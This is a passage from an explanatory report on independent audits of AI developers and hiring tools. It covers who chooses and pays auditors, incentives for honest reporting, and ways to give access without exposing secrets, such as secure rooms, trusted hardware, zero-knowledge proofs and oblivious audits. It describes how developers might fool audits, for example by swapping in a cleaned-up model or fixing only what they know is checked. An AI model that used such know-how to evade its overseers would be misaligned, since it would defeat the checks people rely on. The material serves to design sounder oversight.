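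METR wrote all of these reviews before Anthropic gave it employee-like access, so they can't show how working inside a company affects an evaluator's judgement. METR's staff may write differently after a year inside Anthropic.

### Who picks the auditor under the new rules?

Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires an independent audit every year from 2028. The act also sets rules on access to information, keeping records and publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Auditors will therefore enter negotiations with some right of access. But the developer still arranges its own audit, as employers do in New York and as plants did under Gujarat's ordinary system.

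A federal agreement brings auditors in sooner but with less legal force. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The accord calls for four layers of protection: technical controls, an internal team to monitor them, an outside audit and board oversight. The Free Press Journal describes the accord as "morally binding", which gives nobody a right to sue.

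According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will each hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

The order of these dates is awkward because the companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have any standards for the auditors to check. The companies will also write those standards themselves. A company could choose an auditor it expects to be lenient, give it a modest set of rules to check, and still fully meet the commitment.

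| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | What secures access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary system | The plant | The plant | A legal duty to submit an audit |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | The same legal duty |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's consent |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic's consent |
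| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | State law |
| White House accord | Each company | Each company | Each company's consent |

Amodei now wants the law to require audits and embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes both among five principles for legislation. A legal requirement would protect evaluators if a company changed its mind, but legislators would still have to decide who chooses the evaluators.

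### Making honest reports pay

Several remedies could make an auditor less dependent on the company, and a simple calculation helps to compare them. Suppose an auditor has found a serious problem. Let *p* be the chance that reporting it will cost the auditor the client, and *R* the value of the future work it would lose. Let *d* be the chance that someone discovers the problem if the auditor hides it, and *L* the auditor's loss in that case. An auditor who cares only about money will report the problem if:

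*d* × *L* > *p* × *R*

If reporting a problem gives an auditor a 50% chance of losing $4 million in future work, honesty costs the auditor $2 million on average. If only 10% of hidden problems come to light, discovery would have to cost the auditor more than $20 million to make honesty the better financial choice. Auditors also care about telling the truth, but the Gujarat results suggest that incentives matter a great deal.

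**Pooled payment** removes the company's control over the fee. AI developers could pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to what they spend on computing, and the fund would pay the auditors. This does little if the company still chooses the auditor, because *R* then includes next year's appointment. It also doesn't solve the problem of access. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but a company that disliked its reports could withdraw access, ending METR's work on that company's unreleased models. Money from donors isn't neutral either. Curi reports that critics object to some evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters have long campaigned on the dangers of AI.

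If a regulator assigns the auditor and guarantees access, the company can no longer punish a critical report by hiring someone else, so *p* falls close to zero. Even rare back-checks may then be enough. Assignment by a regulator is the most promising remedy for bias audits of hiring tools, where there are many clients and many possible auditors. With six AI companies and perhaps a handful of capable evaluators, a regulator could not hide who would get the next assignment, and an evaluator might go easy on a company it expected to audit again. The regulator could still rotate evaluators among the companies and assign two at a time, but rotation conflicts with the companies' wish to keep people who know one firm's secrets away from its rivals.

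**Cooling-off periods** address the prospect of a job at the audited company, a reward that the formula leaves out. American law bars a firm from continuing to audit a client if a member of the audit team takes certain senior finance jobs there without first waiting a year. A similar rule could stop evaluators from moving straight to a company they have just examined, and stop former employees from evaluating old colleagues. A ban on all movement between developers and evaluators would exclude many of the people who know how these models work. A narrower rule would exclude fewer of them. It could bar people only from evaluating their own former employer, and require them to disclose family ties and step aside when those ties create a conflict.

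A **body that audits the auditors** would raise *d* by repeating some of their work and raise *L* by barring those who cheat. California has gone furthest towards this. According to the Transparency Coalition, one new law there, AB 1405, sets up a state registry and bars unregistered firms from auditing AI, and another, SB 813, starts work on standards. Virginia is studying a licensing system. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would create licensed "Independent Verification Organizations", according to an opinion article in Fortune (2026).

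A register of approved auditors does not by itself show how well they audit. Having a reputation to protect did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving the accounts of the energy company Enron, though the Transparency Coalition cites the firm's later collapse to argue that accounting firms have reputations to protect. Congress evidently did not think reputation was enough, because in 2002 it created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The board's staff estimated that in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower, but weak audits were still not rare after two decades of regular inspection.

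Governments would have to keep such a body independent too. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, relies on voluntary agreements with developers and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Tech Policy Press argues that CAISI's evaluations are therefore not independent of the industry, however rigorous they may be.

An official inspector could also compare the full version of an evaluator's report with the published one and state publicly whether the redactions make the company look safer than it is. METR has read passages that Anthropic cut from a public report, but only with Anthropic's permission. An official inspector would not need the company's permission, and could also check reports by evaluators whose contracts forbid them to say that anything is missing.

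## Can deep access be given without exposing secrets or personal data?

Companies that refuse access or redact an auditor's report usually cite confidentiality, which covers three different worries: a competitor might learn trade secrets, someone might steal or misuse the model, and auditors might see personal data about applicants or patients.

### How strong are the objections?

**Trade secrets** are most at risk from outside-the-box access, because code, training methods and internal test results can help a competitor that never sees the model. White-box access also reveals a model's design, while black-box access shows little that a paying customer couldn't find out. These risks justify precautions, but they are a weak reason to refuse access. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms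 that test their defences. Casper and colleagues think employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. In the EU, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires a company that withholds an explanation of an automated decision as a trade secret to show it to an authority or court.

**Theft or misuse of the model** is a concern when an auditor can copy the weights or learn enough to rebuild them. The harm depends on the model. A thief could retrain a leading general-purpose model to remove its safeguards and then use it to plan cyberattacks. Someone who stole the hiring tool could sell a copy or coach applicants to score well, which would hurt the developer's business but hardly endanger the public.

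**Personal data** is at risk when auditors see training data or records of past decisions. Even a black-box audit can raise this problem, because realistic test inputs often come from real people. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) gives job applications and patient records as examples of inputs that data protection law covers. In the hiring case, privacy is the strongest objection to deep access, because a leak would harm applicants, who had no say in whether to allow the audit. But an auditor who compares groups needs only counts for each group, which reveal much less than individual records.

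### Sharing counts instead of applications

Biswas and colleagues propose that several auditors, such as employers or hospitals, each test a model with their own records. For the hiring tool, each auditor would share four numbers: how many men and women it tested, and how many of each the tool selected.

The auditors have to add up the employers' counts instead of averaging their selection rates. Suppose the tool selects 5 of 10 women at one employer and 18 of 90 at another. The average of the two rates is 35%, but the tool selected only 23 of the 100 women, or 23%.

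The auditors can't check each other's counts without seeing the records, so they have to trust one another. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones made an unfair model look fair by inventing counts. Biswas and colleagues therefore spread the audit over many rounds and give less weight to auditors whose new counts don't fit their earlier ones. With this defence, clearly unfair models never passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. The defence worked less well for models close to the fairness limit, and the simulation assumed that the dishonest auditors did not coordinate with each other.

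### Contracts and secure rooms

Legal safeguards can cover all three worries. Accounting firms train their staff to handle confidential information, agree to non-disclosure clauses and set specific terms with each client. A contract lets the company punish a leak but doesn't prevent one, so the company still has to trust the auditors. A contract that is too broad can also stop auditors from warning the public, which is why AI developers and evaluators have argued over publication.

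An auditor can write two versions of a report. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full version to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted copy.

A secure room on the company's premises makes copying harder. The developer of the hiring tool could put the model on a computer with no outside connection, let auditors run any test they like, and check what they take out of the room. Nuclear inspection offers a precedent. According to Casper and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors, who visit facilities in person.

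A secure room can protect applicants too. An auditor could match applicants' scores with records of their sex and ethnicity inside the room and leave with only the selection rates. This might have helped the New York auditors who struggled to get such records. But the auditor has to trust that the computer in the room holds the model employers actually use and that the records are complete.

### Testing through an interface

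De facto white-box access lets auditors work remotely while the model stays on the developer's servers. In one version that Casper and colleagues describe, the auditor first gets a mock model and mock data. The auditor uses these to write and correct the tests, then sends the tests to the developer to run on the real model and data. An auditor could use this method to test whether the scoring model picks up applicants' first language, and would see only the result.

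Keeping the weights on the server doesn't guarantee they stay secret. A small sample of the weights probably reveals little of value, but certain intermediate results, such as weights multiplied by activations, may let someone reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and someone else decides. The auditor must also trust the developer to run the test on the right model and report the true result.

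### Protected hardware

Some chips can certify which program they are running. They create a sealed area, known as a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how a client or auditor can check such a machine:

1. The provider publishes its source code and a fingerprint of the finished program, a short code that changes if the program does.
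2. The hardware signs a certificate that identifies the program it is running.
3. The client compares the certificate with the published fingerprint, then sends an encrypted input that only the program inside can read.
4. Public logs keep the certificates, so that an auditor can check later what ran on a given day.

The certified program would also have to check a fingerprint of the weights it loads, so that certification identifies the model as well as the program. The hiring tool could then score recordings without revealing its weights to the auditor or the recordings to the tool's developer.

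Using a sealed area of a chip is much faster than a mathematical proof, but Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that everyone must trust the chip's maker and the provider's setup of the sealed area. A recent test by the security researcher HD Moore also suggests some caution. Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including one that runs only protected machines. Three providers are a small sample, and a prompt can leak before it reaches the protected machine.

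### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer of the hiring tool could use one to show that a particular model gave an applicant a score of 41, while keeping the weights secret. In outline, this takes three steps:

1. **Commit.** The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment. It can't change the weights later without the fingerprint ceasing to match.
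2. **Calculate.** The developer runs the model in whole-number arithmetic and keeps every intermediate value. Each step of the calculation becomes an equation that these values must satisfy.
3. **Prove.** The developer answers random challenges about the equations that it could not have predicted. If any equation is false, its answers will almost certainly contradict each other.

The person checking the proof doesn't have to repeat the calculation. Much of a language model's computation consists of very long sums, and a method called sumcheck lets the checker verify a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds of challenges. Checking a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

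The developer does most of the computation, and until recently large models required too much of it. Proofs for even small models are slow on ordinary processors. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for the largest of three versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took almost nine minutes for 16 tokens (words or parts of words). The table shows results on a single graphics processor. The figures for zkLLM, a system from 2024, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and Xia and colleagues. The other figures come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026).

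| System | Model size (parameters) | Time to prove | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds | 183 kB | Yes |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 220 seconds for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB per text | Yes |

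The systems ran on different hardware and prove slightly different things, so their times are not directly comparable. Making a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens at public prices. But each proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose a secret model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

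Anthropic developed FlashProve to let users check that nobody has swapped the model they are paying for (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). Its overhead is 70 to 95 times what running the model takes (Pogorelec, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). By default, one proof covers only the next token after a text. That would be enough for a tool that outputs its score as a single token, but not for one that writes an assessment.

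Other methods take far less computation but give the checker a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes one that commits to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds. Its guarantee relies on both cryptography and an assumption about how models' internal values differ, and the method reveals some of the weights.

### Is the tool tested the tool in use?

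Suppose the city agency suspects that the developer gave the auditor a cleaned-up version of the hiring tool. The agency could use zero-knowledge proofs to check this without ever seeing the weights:

1. Before the audit, the developer publishes a commitment to its scoring model.
2. The auditor submits test interviews. The developer returns each score with a proof that the committed model produced it.
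3. Six months later, the agency picks 60 real applicants at random from the employer's records. It gets their transcripts, and the scores the recruiter saw, from the employer.
4. The developer must prove that the committed model gives those scores for those transcripts.
5. The agency checks the proofs against the original commitment. If the developer can't prove a score, the agency asks why.

As in an audit with verification queries, 60 checks have about a 95% chance of exposing a tool that scores 5% of applicants differently from the tested model. The agency must trust the mathematics, its own checking software, and the employer to supply true records. To protect applicants as well, the employer could commit to the transcripts, and the proofs could then hide their contents from the agency.

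A ten-minute interview might contain 1,500 words, or around 2,000 tokens. At zkLLM's speed for a model with 13 billion parameters, 60 proofs would take one processor about 13 hours, which is practical for a yearly check. Proving the scores of 100,000 applicants would take the same processor two and a half years. FlashProve is faster, but its published results are for texts of 1,024 tokens, shorter than this interview.

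Even an honest developer could fail this check if its proof covers one version of the model and it uses another. Models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the results can vary slightly between machines. Sable's proof instead covers a version that uses whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, that version chose a different next token from the original 13.7% of the time, although it scored only 1.4 percentage points lower on a broad knowledge test. The developer would therefore have to use the whole-number version for real applicants too.

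### Oblivious audits

A company that can see what an auditor is checking can fix only that. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators made in its public ad library, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found. A company may need to change very few answers to mislead an audit. In an audit of 200 men and 200 women, changing two answers can reduce the measured gap between the groups by one percentage point.

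An oblivious audit hides from the developer which answers the auditor examines. In the hiring case, the developer and the auditor agree on a large set of test interviews. The developer scores all of them and commits to the results, so it can't change them later. The auditor then retrieves a random selection using a technique called private information retrieval.

Suppose the developer has four answers and the auditor wants the second. The auditor encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 0 and 0 separately and sends them to the developer. The developer multiplies each encrypted number by the corresponding answer and adds up the results, but can't read the encrypted numbers or the results. The total is an encrypted copy of the second answer, which only the auditor can decrypt.

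Retrieving an answer took about a thousandth of a second from a 128 KiB database and less than four seconds from an 8 GiB one. The developer reveals no more than in an ordinary audit, because the auditor learns only the answers it retrieves.

The developer can still cheat, but it has to alter answers across the whole set. Godinot and colleagues calculated that, on the COMPAS data, a developer would have to alter 39 of 1,389 answers to hide half of the racial gap in an ordinary audit, and 156 of 2,778 in an oblivious one. This doubles the altered share from 2.8% to 5.6%, so the auditor's verification queries are more likely to expose the cheating.

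The auditor needs those queries because an oblivious audit doesn't prove that the answers came from the real tool. The developer also sees every interview in the set, so the method doesn't protect applicants if the interviews are real. Running the tool on encrypted interviews would hide them from the developer, but it is much slower.

### What a proof can't settle

If bad audio garbles an applicant's transcript and the model scores it at 41, the developer can still prove that the committed model produced that score. Extending the proof to cover the speech recognition would only confirm that the software ran as designed, even though the transcript was wrong.

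A developer could prove that its tool has an impact ratio of 0.95 on 2,000 recordings, all made by native speakers in quiet rooms. The proof would be valid but would give little evidence of how the tool treats other applicants. The auditor should therefore choose the inputs, as in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for checking how well a trained model performs. The developer can reuse its commitment to the weights in later audits, and Xia and colleagues list a time of 131 seconds for 512 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model, a figure that adds up separately timed parts of the calculation. But the auditor still needs realistic interviews and has to handle the personal data in them.

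Someone also has to choose which statement to prove. A proof that the gap between men and women is under 6 points doesn't show that 6 points is an acceptable limit, or that the score predicts who will do the job well.

A proof also cannot show what the developer knew, so an auditor still needs its internal documents and staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise documents too sensitive to share. The auditor would then have to trust the summary, which could leave out the one document that matters. The department behind Robodebt left out such a document when it answered the Ombudsman.
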